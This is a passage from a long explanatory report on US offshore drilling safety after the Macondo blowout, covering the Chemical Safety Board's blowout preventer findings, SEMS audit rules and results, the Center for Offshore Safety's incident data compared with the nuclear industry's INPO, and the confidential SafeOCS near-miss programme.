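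Hart Energy's *CSB applies new term explain Macondo drillpipe buckling* reports that the Board calls the cause of the buckling "effective compression". When the pressure inside a pipe is much higher than the pressure outside it, the pipe can bow sideways as if it were being squeezed from both ends. At Macondo, this pushed the pipe away from the centre of the preventer. The blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut the pipe and close the well, then punctured the pipe without sealing the well.

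Earlier investigators had also seen that the pipe was bent, but assumed it had buckled days into the blowout. According to Drilling Contractor, the Board concluded that it probably buckled in the first few minutes. The Board also concluded, contrary to some other inquiries, that the ram probably closed that same night, as Mufson reported in *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures* (2014). If the ram closed late, the priority would be a more reliable trigger, but if it closed on time and still failed, rig owners also need blades that can cut an off-centre pipe.

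The Board found that the trigger was also in poor condition. The preventer had two control pods, blue and yellow, and either one was supposed to close the ram automatically if it lost contact with the rig. A wiring fault had drained the blue pod's battery, so that pod could not work. The yellow pod had a miswired solenoid, an electrically operated valve, whose two coils worked against each other. The Board thought this pod probably worked only because another flat battery had disabled one of the coils.

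Much of this came from physical evidence and engineering analysis. Consultants to the Board reported on the wiring and batteries in CSB's *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014) and on the position of the pipe in CSB's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014). The Board also tested a solenoid of the same type. The dispute over access to the preventer was therefore at least as important to these findings as the dispute over documents. Transocean's papers probably mattered more for the last two volumes, which deal with management and regulation.

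In those volumes, published in April 2016, the Board criticised the companies and the regulator for paying too much attention to injury rates and too little to the condition of the barriers against a blowout. On the day of the explosion, visiting BP and Transocean executives had praised the crew for going seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work for a day. The Board recommended that the industry and the regulator develop process safety indicators and use them to find weak barriers before an accident.

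### Six years to a final report

By then the industry had waited six years for the Board's conclusions. BSEE issued new rules for well control equipment in the same month, so the last two volumes came too late to influence them. The appeal judges had worried in 2013 that delay might keep the Board from preventing a similar accident. Although nobody could have counted on it, no comparable disaster happened in American waters during the investigation.

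Transocean was responsible for only part of the delay. It held back documents for about 33 months after the first subpoenas, but the Board then took another 32 months to finish. The Board had planned to publish the last two volumes in late 2014. In *Statement by CSB Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso Regarding the Federal Appeals Court Action*, Moure-Eraso (2015) hoped to have a final version ready by June 2015 and admitted that the case had "severely taxed" the Board's limited resources.

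### Named evidence and confidential reports

All these investigators needed the names of the companies and people involved. To explain the cement failure, they had to know which laboratory had run a test, who received the result and whether that person had opened the email. Because BP and Transocean blamed each other, the investigators also had to compare what each company's people said with data from the rig. Companies report their mistakes to a confidential programme, by contrast, because it promises that nobody outside the programme will learn whose mistakes they were.

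The Transocean case suggests that legal protection does not always win a company's cooperation. The Board could not punish Transocean, and nobody could use the Board's conclusions in a suit for damages. Transocean still fought the Board for years without explaining to the judges what it stood to lose. It may have feared more damaging findings while other cases were pending, but this is a guess. BP had more at stake and cooperated with the Board, so the case does not show that companies will always resist.

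Compelling disclosure can also lead companies to record and share less. The Board's subpoenas covered everything Transocean's internal investigators had gathered. A company that expects similar subpoenas has a reason to write less down, or to have its lawyers run the inquiry and claim legal privilege over the results. The near misses that would be most useful to other companies could then go unrecorded.

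One way to reduce the conflict is to protect the reports that companies send to a sharing programme, as the law does for SafeOCS, while leaving their ordinary logs, emails and test results open to subpoena. Investigators could then reconstruct a disaster without opening the confidential database. This works only if an agency has the power to demand the companies' ordinary records and is willing to go to court for them.

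### Will the Board survive?

The Chemical Safety Board may not exist for much longer. The Trump administration proposed closing it in the 2026 budget, according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025), but Congress funded it anyway, as King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* reports. The administration tried again for 2027, with a request for $0 in CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*.

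Congress has so far resisted this too. An early House bill would have given the Board $8 million, $6 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*. The version the committee approved in June would keep the Board's funding unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reports that Congress passed a stopgap bill in September to keep federal agencies open through 11 December 2026.

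If the Board closes, the Coast Guard and the Interior Department could still compel evidence after a blowout. But Interior would be investigating an accident on a rig it had regulated. As in 2010, it would do so through a bureau that also leases the seabed to oil companies.

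## What do the safety management rules make companies record, and who reads it?

Six months after the Macondo blowout, the Interior Department required every oil and gas operator on the Outer Continental Shelf to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). A SEMS sets out in writing how the company identifies hazards, approves changes, maintains equipment and investigates accidents. Every three years, an outside auditor checks whether the company follows it. These requirements produce many records of near misses and weak barriers, but companies keep most of them internal.

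### From voluntary to compulsory

The rules began as Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), a voluntary safety management programme for offshore operators written in 1993 by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association. In 2006 the regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, asked for views on making some or all of it compulsory. According to BSEE's *Latest SEMs News*, the agency proposed in June 2009 to require only four elements: hazards analysis, management of change, operating procedures and mechanical integrity (keeping critical equipment fit for use). It chose these because its accident reports often showed poor awareness of risk and poor discipline.

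The Minerals Management Service had not finished that rule when the Macondo well blew out. Its temporary replacement, BOEMRE, went further in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), which made all 13 elements of RP 75 compulsory. In April 2013 BSEE added four more, which deal mainly with workers' power to stop dangerous work and their part in running the system. It also required operators to use accredited outside auditors from June 2015. MarineLink reported that 72 of the 84 operators met the first audit deadline, in November 2013.

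### One change of cement, 17 elements

Suppose an operator decides to change the cement recipe a few days before cementing a well. The table shows what each element of the current rule, the eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, would require the operator to put in writing.

| Element | What the operator needs on paper |
|---|---|
| General | A safety policy, and a management review of the whole system at least once a year |
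| Safety and environmental information | Design facts, such as pressure and temperature limits and a description of the well control systems |
| Hazards analysis | An analysis of the facility's hazards, plus a job safety analysis listing each step of the cementing, its dangers and the precautions |
| Management of change | The technical basis for the new recipe, its effect on safety, the time needed and how managers approve it |
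| Operating procedures | Instructions for the job, with any revisions, and the hazards of the chemicals |
| Safe work practices | A safety agreement with the cementing contractor, and evidence that its workers know the job |
| Training | A training programme that covers the change, and the instructors' qualifications |
| Mechanical integrity | A dated, signed record of each inspection and test of critical equipment |
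| Pre-startup review | Probably nothing, since this applies to new or significantly modified facilities |
| Emergency response | An emergency plan, and a critique of each drill |
| Investigation of incidents | If the job goes wrong, the causes and the recommended changes |
| Auditing | The auditor's report, and a plan to correct any deficiencies |
| Recordkeeping | Copies of these records, kept for six years in some cases and two in others |
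| Stop-work authority | A statement in the job safety analysis that anyone may stop dangerous work |
| Ultimate work authority | A clear statement of who is in charge at any time |
| Employee participation | A plan for involving workers in the SEMS |
| Reporting unsafe conditions | A posted notice explaining how to report them |

The management of change element would have mattered most at Macondo. The operator must review a change before making it, and inform and train the workers whose jobs it affects, including contractors. The rule does not mention laboratory tests, so BP could still have approved a foam cement without seeing the final results. But it would have struggled to write down a technical basis without them. The same element covers changes of personnel, so BP would have had to review the arrival of Bob Kaluza, the well site leader who was new to the rig.

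Stop-work authority might have helped less. It lets any worker, including a contractor's, halt a job without fear of reprisal, and everyone must obey at once. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority decides the danger has passed. But stop-work authority applies to "imminent risk or danger", meaning conditions that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The Weatherford technician who worried about the centralisers could not easily have shown that the danger was imminent. A worker who saw 1,400 psi on the drill pipe during the pressure test would have had a better case, but only if he had understood the reading.

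The law requires the operator, not its contractors, to run a SEMS. The operator must check a contractor's safety record before hiring it, agree with it in writing on safety practices, and periodically evaluate the contractor's workers.

### Where a near miss goes

Suppose a cementer notices, just before pumping starts, that the dry cement on the rig matches the old recipe. The crew stops, and nobody is hurt. What happens to the record of this near miss?

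An operator must investigate every incident that has serious consequences, but it must investigate a near miss only if its managers or the regulator decide that the event could have had such consequences. The regulator can't assess a problem with the cement if it never hears about it, so in practice the managers decide.

If an operator does investigate an incident, people who know the work must establish what happened, which human and other factors contributed, and what should change. The operator then records its response to each finding and looks for root causes that the incident shares with others. It must send the conclusions to its similar facilities and the appropriate staff. It also keeps the findings for its next hazards analysis or audit. This is a sensible use of a near miss, because the analysis must consider earlier incidents in the same operation.

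Operators do not typically have to send the results of these investigations to the regulator or share them with anyone else, as SafeOCS notes in explaining why its own programme exists. In a statement on the rule's paperwork, BSEE (2018) wrote that most of the information can stay with the operator unless BSEE specifically requests it. The regulator can demand the file on the wrong cement, but only if it knows the file exists. Operators do routinely submit audit documents and an annual form, BSEE-0131, with figures on injuries and hours worked. Separate rules cover accidents and failed equipment.

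Another operator could therefore hire the same cementing contractor the following week and hear nothing from the first operator about the mix-up. The duty to pass on lessons applies only within the operator's own organisation. The Sedco 711 warning came from a contractor working for a different operator, so today's rule would not have required anyone to pass it on to the Deepwater Horizon.

An outside auditor may never see some of the paperwork either, because operators can discard job safety analyses and records of changes after two years, while audits happen every three years.

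### How the audits work

A new operator needs its first audit within two years of starting its SEMS. Exploratory drilling in the Arctic requires one every year. The operator hires the auditing firm, which must be accredited by a body the regulator has approved. The Center for Offshore Safety fills this role. The lead auditor can't be affiliated with the operator, but the rest of the team can include the operator's employees.

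The operator sends BSEE a plan at least 30 days before the audit, and BSEE can change the list of facilities to visit. The auditors examine documents in the operator's offices and visit 15 percent of its facilities, where they interview workers and compare the work with the written procedures. Within 60 days after the audit, the operator must send BSEE the auditors' report and a corrective action plan that names the people responsible for fixing the deficiencies. BSEE also asked for quarterly updates until the operator had finished the fixes. If BSEE found shortcomings in a company's SEMS, it could issue a citation, seek a fine or begin proceedings to disqualify the company as an operator.

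The threat of punishment seems to have affected the first reports. BSEE's October 2020 analysis, *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations*, lists "fear of reporting details" and receiving citations among the features of the first round, along with strict adherence to a checklist. BSEE struggled to learn much from those reports. Later reports contained more detail, perhaps because the fear faded as operators got used to the system, or because the accredited auditors wrote better reports.

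The regulator reads the audits and publishes some of the findings, combined across operators. For example, BSEE's *Common Operator Deficiencies Discovered by Safety Environmental Management System (SEMS) Audits* (May 2020) listed the most common findings from 41 operators under each of the 17 elements. This is a form of data sharing, but it depends on what auditors notice at a sample of facilities every three years.

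### What the auditors found

BSEE's 2020 analysis covers the third round of audits, which ran from mid-2017 to mid-2020. Operators working in water more than 200 metres deep averaged 5 deficiencies per audit, while the others averaged 11. The others tended to have older platforms closer to shore, and BSEE thought the deepwater operators might also be more experienced with safety management.

This count does not measure the risk of disaster. Auditors found both missing signatures and pressure tests done below the required pressure, and the count gives them equal weight. The Macondo well, which blew out in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, was itself in deep water.

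Over 60 percent of the deficiencies were in five elements: safe work practices, mechanical integrity, hazards analysis, operating procedures and management of change. Four of these are the ones the old regulator singled out in 2009. Auditors found unlabelled chemicals, heavily corroded cranes and worn hoses still in use. Some requests to approve a change had sat in the tracking system for months with no apparent review.

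Operators often responded by fixing only what the auditor had seen. BSEE classed about 40 percent of their corrective actions as simple corrections, such as moving a chemical into a proper container or adding a box to a form. Only about 5 to 20 percent, depending on the element, dealt with the underlying causes. In one such case, an operator concluded that monthly inspections of its lifting gear were too infrequent to catch hazards and decided to inspect the gear before each use.

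The rule partly explains the quick fixes. It requires operators to look for common root causes after an incident, but does not explicitly require this in the plans that follow an audit. BSEE recommended in 2020 that every plan include steps to identify root causes, but its analysis of the fourth round still found many actions "remedial or superficial", including correcting documents and restocking protective equipment (BSEE, 2024).

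| Audit round | Reports | Deficiencies per audit | In the five worst elements | In the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2014 to 2017 | 60 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Third, 2017 to 2020 | 52 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Fourth, 2020 to 2023 | 50 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

The fourth round also showed that auditors rarely visit drilling rigs, which is a serious gap in a system that the government expanded because of a blowout on one. Of the 48 rigs and similar vessels active in early 2023, half had never had a SEMS audit, and only 13 had one in that round. By contrast, auditors had visited about 84 percent of production facilities in water deeper than 200 metres at least once. Because rigs come and go on short contracts, operators may argue that a newly hired rig has too few records to examine or that a departing one is not worth auditing, and BSEE doubted that its rules let it insist on an audit.

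### Is it only paperwork?

Critics of safety management systems worry that companies will produce documents to satisfy auditors without changing how they work. The regulator's own evidence gives this worry some support. BSEE's *SEMS Program Summary* (2014) found that companies often documented a requirement for hazards analysis without using the analysis to guide the rest of the system. At an industry conference, a BSEE official complained that operators were running connected elements as separate programmes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OTC*. Ten years later, BSEE concluded that the requirements themselves "focus on documentation" and do too little to combine the elements into a single approach to managing risk.

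Some auditors also treated the work as a formality. In the fourth round, BSEE noticed very similar compliments in many reports by the same auditors. Fifteen findings praised the commitment and openness of an operator's leadership towards its SEMS and the audit, which is of little use to anyone on a rig.

The best reply is that an auditor needs a written procedure to show that a crew is not following it. Between the second and third audit rounds, missing or badly designed procedures fell from 41 to 26 percent of deficiencies, while failures to carry out procedures rose from 39 to 50 percent. BSEE saw this as progress because companies had to write the procedures first and were now learning to use them. Deficiencies per audit also fell by about a sixth between the second and fourth rounds.

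That fall is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The average for the five worst elements, which BSEE associates with significant operational risk, was slightly higher in the fourth round than in the second, so the whole fall came from the other 12. The number of operators also shrank through mergers and buyouts. If the companies that disappeared had more deficiencies than the rest, the average would have fallen without anyone improving. BSEE described "stalled progress" in managing operational risks.

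So the objection is right about much of the system, but not all of it. The rules have made every operator write down how it controls its hazards, and auditors have used those documents to find real faults. There is much less evidence that operators learn from the faults after correcting the paperwork.

### The update that has not arrived

The rule still relies on the third edition of RP 75, from 2004. The American Petroleum Institute published a fourth edition in December 2019, partly to fix the disconnected elements. It builds risk management, human performance and continual improvement into every part of the system. Operators may follow it, but under federal law a new edition of an industry standard becomes binding only when the regulator adopts it by name. Auditors in the fourth round therefore had to judge companies against the third edition.

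In its 2024 analysis, BSEE supported adopting the new edition. In mid-2025, BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* listed a planned rule, SEMS III, that would adopt it, cover the cybersecurity of the computers that control offshore equipment, and update the audit requirements. BSEE does not appear to have published a proposal since.

In June 2026 the regulator, BSEE, issued a final rule that updated 40 industry standards but kept the 2004 edition of RP 75 and the 2012 editions of the auditing standards. The rule took effect on 10 August. Most of the updates concerned the measurement of oil and gas.

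If SEMS III is adopted, it may not be permanent, because the same 2025 agenda included a plan to make future offshore regulations expire after five years unless the Interior Department extends them. The agenda's description of SEMS III also doesn't mention any duty to share near-miss investigations with the regulator or other companies.

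## What does the Center for Offshore Safety collect, and how much does it miss?

No federal rule requires offshore operators to tell other companies about their near misses. The industry's main American body for sharing them voluntarily is the Center for Offshore Safety (COS). Its members send it figures on their accidents and short accounts of what went wrong. The industry set up COS after the National Oil Spill Commission called for a safety institute, but the Commission had wanted a much tougher one.

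### The nuclear model

The Commission made its proposal in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. It thought the government would never match the industry's technical expertise, so it wanted companies to police one another as well. Its model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

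When the Commission studied INPO, it found that INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing up and reviewing the findings. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors. The others were on loan from the industry and took what they learned back to their own plants. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

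INPO also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose site scored a 4 had to explain why on the spot. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

The utilities' mutual insurer could also look at the grades, and it charged lower premiums for the best plants. It required plant owners to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight from elsewhere, though no owner had ever tried the second option.

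INPO's reputation for toughness dates from a dispute over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The federal nuclear regulator eventually shut the plant. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

The Commission credited INPO with part of the nuclear industry's improvement since the 1980s, although federal regulators were also active during that period. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants too gently and that the industry pays for its services.

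The Commission saw several obstacles to using the same system offshore. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling rigs move around and carry equipment that companies want to hide from competitors. Oil companies also vary much more in size than nuclear companies, and they worried that cooperation could expose them to antitrust claims. There were too many offshore facilities to inspect at once. But the number of exploratory rigs was close to the number of nuclear sites, so the Commission suggested starting with the riskiest operations. It also pointed out that the government owns the oil and could make membership a condition of access to it.

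COS adopted very little of this.

| | INPO, as the Commission described it | COS |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from lobbying | A separate non-profit body, run by a board of nuclear executives | Part of the industry's main trade association |
| Membership | Every plant owner belongs, and the insurer insists on it | Voluntary |
| Inspections | Its own teams visit every site every two years | It accredits the firms that operators hire to audit their SEMS |
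| Ratings | A grade for each site, revealed to all the chief executives | Combined figures, without company names |
| Financial pressure | Better grades bring cheaper insurance | A company can meet all the SEMS rules without joining |

### Inside the trade association

The Commission insisted most firmly on independence from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for the industry and writes many of its technical standards. One industry representative told the Commission that API's proposed safety standards increasingly reflected a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could already meet.

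API had also resisted compulsory reporting. The National Academies' *U.S. Offshore Safety Regulation Pertaining to Safety Culture* (2016) describes how API opposed a 2006 rule that required fuller accident reports, and objected especially to reporting gas releases. The final rule covered gas releases only if they shut down equipment or a process, so American figures on gas releases were not comparable with those of other countries.

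The industry put the new Center for Offshore Safety (COS) inside API. API's *Offshore Development* (2017) says that "industry" founded COS in 2011, while the National Academies call it a unit of API. Winter (2022), an API communications manager, describes it as "API administered" in *Safety first, safety always*. COS publishes its annual reports on API's website, through the page *The Center for Offshore Safety*.

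In April 2013 most of the former commissioners repeated that COS needed to leave API to be widely credible. Three years later, the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* recommended an independent safety organisation with "no advocacy role", in which every company on the OCS would take part. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), COS's then director, Charlie Williams, said he would love every company to join and that non-members could already use COS's audit tools free of charge. His reported answers did not address independence.

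One practical advantage of the link to API is that it has made COS cheaper to join. COS at first admitted only deepwater operators as full members. It opened to every company on the OCS in early 2015, but smaller shallow-water companies stayed out because of the cost. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance* counted 14 operators, six drilling contractors and ten service or equipment firms as members in May 2016. In 2021 API stopped charging its own members extra to join COS, and COS cut its fee for other companies to $5,000 a year. Hart Energy's *Safety First, Safety Always*, an article from its "industry voice" section, names four companies that joined after the change, including the operators Arena Offshore and Apache.

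COS members worked about 60 percent of all OCS hours in 2019 and 78 percent in 2024. An independent centre would have to find its own income, and higher fees could drive the small operators away again unless the government made them join.

### What the members send in

The Center for Offshore Safety (COS) has collected its members' safety figures since 2013. Its first annual report, released in April 2015, recorded no deaths or losses of well control in 42 million hours of deepwater work in 2013, according to World Oil's *Center for Offshore Safety report highlights U.S. offshore oil and gas industry's* (2015).

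The reports sort incidents into safety performance indicators (SPIs). SPI 1 covers the most serious events, and SPI 2 covers less severe but still significant ones. An event belongs in a category if it meets any of the tests below, which come from the National Academies.

| Type of harm or failure | SPI 1 | SPI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | A death, or five or more injuries in one event | A recordable injury |
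| Escape of hazardous material | A Tier 1 process safety event | A Tier 2 process safety event |
| Well control | A loss of well control | A loss of well control with "multiple barrier system failures and challenges" |
| Damage | $1 million or more | A collision that causes more than $25,000 of damage |
| Oil spill | 10,000 gallons or more into water | |
| Lifting | | A mechanical lifting incident |
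| Position | | A vessel or rig drifts or drives off its location |
| Lifeboats | | An event with a lifeboat, life raft or rescue boat |

A Tier 1 process safety event is an unplanned or uncontrolled escape of hazardous material with serious results, such as a death, an evacuation or an explosion. A Tier 2 event is a smaller escape, such as one that leads to a fire causing $25,000 of damage.

Under these definitions, a fatal fall and a blowout each add one to SPI 1. The National Academies object that mixing personal safety with process safety makes the indicator much less useful for judging the risk of a disaster. COS publishes the number of events of each type, so readers can separate them, but it does not calculate a rate for each type.

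Other indicators overlap with these two. SPI 3 covers the SPI 1 and SPI 2 events that involved failed equipment. These fell from almost 60 percent of all SPI 1 and SPI 2 events in 2017 to 16 percent in 2020, then rose to 35 percent in 2021. SPI 4 covers incidents involving cranes and the handling of people or materials.

The most useful figure for process safety may be a leading indicator, the share of planned maintenance, inspection and testing on critical equipment that companies complete on time. Operators averaged 89.2 percent in 2021, and contractors 98.4 percent. The worst operator completed 72.4 percent. COS's readers cannot tell which company that was, whereas INPO would have named it to its rivals.

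Members also send COS learning-from-incident reports, which explain the causes of their SPI 1 and SPI 2 events. They can add any "high value learning event", a less serious incident or near miss that others could learn from. COS sorts the causes into areas for improvement. In 2021 the most common were operating procedures or safe work practices (37 percent), the design or layout of equipment (30 percent), and the quality of planning and preparation (26 percent). These categories can help a manager decide where to spend a training budget, but they are too broad for a drilling crew to learn which procedure failed.

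### Safety Shares

Crews can read about single incidents in Safety Shares, which COS has published since 2013. Each is usually one page long and explains what happened, what went wrong and what the company did about it. Member companies submit them voluntarily from operations anywhere in the world. COS publishes them without company names, and anyone can download them.

Russell Holmes, the current director of COS, described its Safety Shares programme in August 2025. Recent Safety Shares cover a corroded piece of pipe that fell while a crew was dismantling a structure, and a pulley assembly that failed during a heavy lift. Supervisors are meant to discuss them with a crew just before it does similar work. For instance, before sending someone into a confined space, a supervisor can choose from several Safety Shares about that job.

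COS arranges Safety Shares by themes such as dropped objects, lifting and process safety, which could help drilling crews find a warning like the one Transocean filed under "completion". But each Safety Share is a single page with little room for pressures, test results or designs, and an engineer who wants more detail does not know which company to call. Safety Shares also don't show how common a problem is, because members choose which incidents to submit.

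### Ten serious events or fourteen

COS members work more hours in some years than in others, so COS also reports SPI 1 events per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Members reported 10 events in about 45 million hours in 2021:

10 ÷ 45,000,000 × 200,000 = 0.044

In 2020 they reported 14 events in about 34 million hours, a rate of 0.082, or 0.081 with COS's unrounded hours. The reported rate fell by almost half in one year.

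The drop from 14 events in 2020 to 10 in 2021 could easily be chance. Members worked 34 million of the combined 79 million hours in 2020, or 43 percent, so if the risk per hour was the same in both years, about 10 of the 24 events should have happened in 2020 and about 14 in 2021. If the events were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as unlikely as the real one about 15 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent before they treat a difference as real, and members would have had to report seven events or fewer in 2021 to meet that standard.

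The rise in the previous year is harder to attribute to chance. Members reported 4 SPI 1 events in 44 million hours in 2019 and 14 events in 2020, and the same calculation gives a probability of less than half a percent for a rise that large. Either 2020 was a bad year or companies had started to report more fully. In either case, part of the fall in 2021 may be a return to normal. COS also changed its membership terms in 2021, so the 2020 and 2021 figures may not cover the same companies.

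### The claims for 2023

Holmes writes that Safety Shares are producing "measurable reductions in industry incidents". As evidence, he cites the members' results for 2023. In more than 55 million hours of work, they had no deaths and no losses of well control at the two most serious levels. They also had 51 percent fewer lifting incidents than in 2020.

The figure for deaths seems right, but it doesn't distinguish the members from other companies. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by the retired federal regulator Bud Danenberger, reports that nobody died in a work accident anywhere in OCS oil and gas operations that year.

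The comparison for lifting incidents starts from an unusually bad year. According to the National Academies, members' SPI 4 rate peaked in 2020 at 0.945 per 200,000 hours and fell by a third, to 0.623, in 2021. A comparison with an average of several earlier years would be fairer. The regulator's count, which covers every company on the OCS, rose from 274 lifting incidents in 2020 to 388 in 2024, according to BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics*. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, because the regulator's count isn't adjusted for hours worked, may use a different definition, and includes companies outside COS. But it doesn't support a claim that lifting incidents became less frequent across the industry.

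Holmes also reports a fourth consecutive year of decline in "serious incidents" but doesn't specify the indicator. It can't be the number of SPI 1 events, which more than tripled in 2020.

Even if incidents did fall, other causes are possible, such as newer equipment or a different mix of work. COS could test whether Safety Shares helped by comparing crews that discuss them before a job with similar crews that do not, but Holmes offers no such comparison.

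### The deaths that COS did not count

Danenberger makes the most detailed criticism of COS's figures in a post on Bud's Offshore Energy about COS's report for 2024. He compares the deaths that COS lists with the regulator's records.

| Year | Deaths in COS's report | Deaths from work accidents in BSEE's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 4 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 |
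| Total | 3 | 12 |

COS therefore recorded a quarter of the deaths. BSEE classed at least eight other deaths in 2020 and 2021 as non-occupational. Danenberger thinks the industry should take an interest in these too, since companies claim to look after workers' health as well as their safety.

COS reports only on its members' operations, which accounts for six of the nine missing deaths. These include all five deaths in 2022, which happened at two non-member operators. Four people died when a helicopter crashed on a platform's landing deck, and one died during repair work on a well. The sixth death was in 2021 at Fieldwood, also a non-member.

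The reply doesn't hold for 2024. COS reported no deaths that year, but according to Danenberger one worker died during a decommissioning operation (the removal of old wells and platforms) for a COS member. Danenberger doesn't say who was operating when the two people missing from the 2020 figures died. COS recorded three of its members' four deaths if neither of those two involved a member, or three of six if both did. Deaths are the easiest incidents to verify, so a reader has reason to wonder how complete the figures for injuries and near misses are.

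Danenberger accepts that COS members accounted for 78 percent of OCS activity in 2024, which matches the regulator's data on hours worked, but he points out that their share of incidents could differ. Companies outside COS had at least half of the 12 deaths, although they worked well under half of the hours. This is good evidence that COS's figures can't represent the whole industry, but weak evidence that non-members are more dangerous, because one helicopter crash caused four of the deaths.

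Danenberger names several sizeable operators that were not COS members, including LLOG, Walter and W&T, and many smaller ones in the Gulf. Cox, which had by far the most violations in 2024, was also not a member. None of the contractors that run most shallow-water platforms were members, and no operators from the Pacific or Alaska took part.

Only two drilling contractors, Helmerich & Payne and Valaris, belonged to the Center for Offshore Safety (COS). Noble, Seadrill and Transocean did not, so COS hears about accidents on their rigs only when the rigs are working for a member. Transocean employed nine of the 11 people who died on the Deepwater Horizon.

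### What Danenberger would change

Bud's Offshore Energy gives COS credit for strengthening companies' safety management and for spreading good practices. Danenberger's complaint is about the data, and he proposes several remedies:

- An independent body with no ties to an advocacy organisation should collect the reports and charge fees only to cover its costs.
- Every operating company should have to take part and report fully, either under a contract or because the regulator requires it, perhaps as part of SEMS.
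- The independent body should audit what companies send in.
- The annual report should name the companies responsible for SPI 1 and SPI 2 events.

Compulsory membership would do the most to close the gap, because most of the missing deaths were at companies that had never joined. It would also prevent small operators from leaving if an independent centre charged them more. Independence from API would not by itself have added any of those six deaths to the figures, but it might make the centre more willing to publicise bad results, since a body inside a lobbying organisation has little reason to draw attention to figures that could justify new rules.

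Naming companies is more contentious, because many of them report only if they can stay anonymous. But COS's anonymity hides very little about deaths and other grave accidents, because the regulator already posts operators' names with its raw incident data. Danenberger's proposal would leave less serious near misses anonymous. The borderline cases are in SPI 2, such as a lifeboat failure that hurt nobody, which a company might hesitate to report if its name would be published with it. INPO's practice suggests a compromise in which chief executives would see one another's results but the public would not.

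COS could deal with the 2024 omission without any of these reforms, by checking its list of deaths against the regulator's before it publishes.

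## How does SafeOCS keep a company's identity secret?

The law requires SafeOCS to leave company names out of its reports, whereas the Center for Offshore Safety does so by choice. SafeOCS staff may not reveal which company sent a confidential report, and anyone who wilfully does so can go to prison for up to five years. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) runs the programme, although BSEE sponsored it and wrote the rules that make some reports compulsory.

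### Why BSEE gave the work to statisticians

If BSEE had collected near-miss reports itself, companies would have been admitting safety problems to the agency that inspected and fined them. Even if BSEE had promised to keep a report confidential, its inspectors might have felt obliged to act on a violation, and a freedom-of-information request or a court order could have forced BSEE to release the report.

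BTS can make a stronger promise. It belongs to the Transportation Department and has no power to fine anyone, according to SafeOCS's *General FAQs*. Its job is to publish statistics about groups, which it can do without revealing what a particular company did. *BSEE, BTS to launch voluntary, confidential near-miss reporting system* (Endress and Hsieh, 2015) reports that a BSEE official, Robert Middleton, told drilling contractors in February 2015 that BSEE could not use the reports to regulate companies or cite them for violations. He also said that BSEE would not see the findings before publication.

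BSEE also needed help with the analysis because it lacked the expertise to find trends in large, complex data sets, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Revisions* (2022), comments that the institute and six other trade associations sent to BSEE. These associations have an interest in saying this because they want to keep their members' reports away from the regulator, but BTS did already employ statisticians.

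### From individual workers to company databases

BSEE and BTS signed their agreement in August 2013, according to a notice from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. (A BSEE announcement gives the date as November, but Goldberg (2013), in *BSEE, DOT To Track Offshore Drilling Disaster Near Misses*, had already reported the plan on 28 August.)

SafeOCS opened in May 2015 with a telephone line, and a website was due to follow a month later. According to MarineLink's *BSEE Launches Efforts to Reduce Offshore Risk* (2015), it accepted near-miss reports from individual offshore workers as well as companies. A worker who saw a dangerous lift could therefore report it without going through an employer.

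In October 2016 the two agencies extended the programme to equipment failures. Operators already had to report failures of well control equipment, and they could now send those reports to SafeOCS instead of BSEE. From 7 November they had to report failures of the safety valves used in production to SafeOCS. SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which BSEE's director encouraged companies to start using the system quickly.

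BTS then changed how the voluntary part of the programme collected reports. In January 2018 it began planning a pilot with nine companies (six operators, two drilling companies and one service company). BTS would take near-miss records in bulk from the databases that companies already kept, instead of waiting for people to call. Each company had its own categories and formats, and BTS wanted to combine the records without making anyone reformat them, according to the trade magazine JPT. The pilot became the Industry Safety Data (ISD) programme.

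By July 2018 only companies were reporting. *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data (ISD) Program* (Collia and Pittman, 2018), a presentation by the programme's managers at BTS and BSEE, mentions this change but gives no reason for it. One likely reason is that a company's database contains the results of its investigation, while a worker may know only what happened on deck. Bulk transfers also produce far more records than a telephone line. SafeOCS still lists individuals as a possible source of duplicate reports, but it currently invites only companies to take part.

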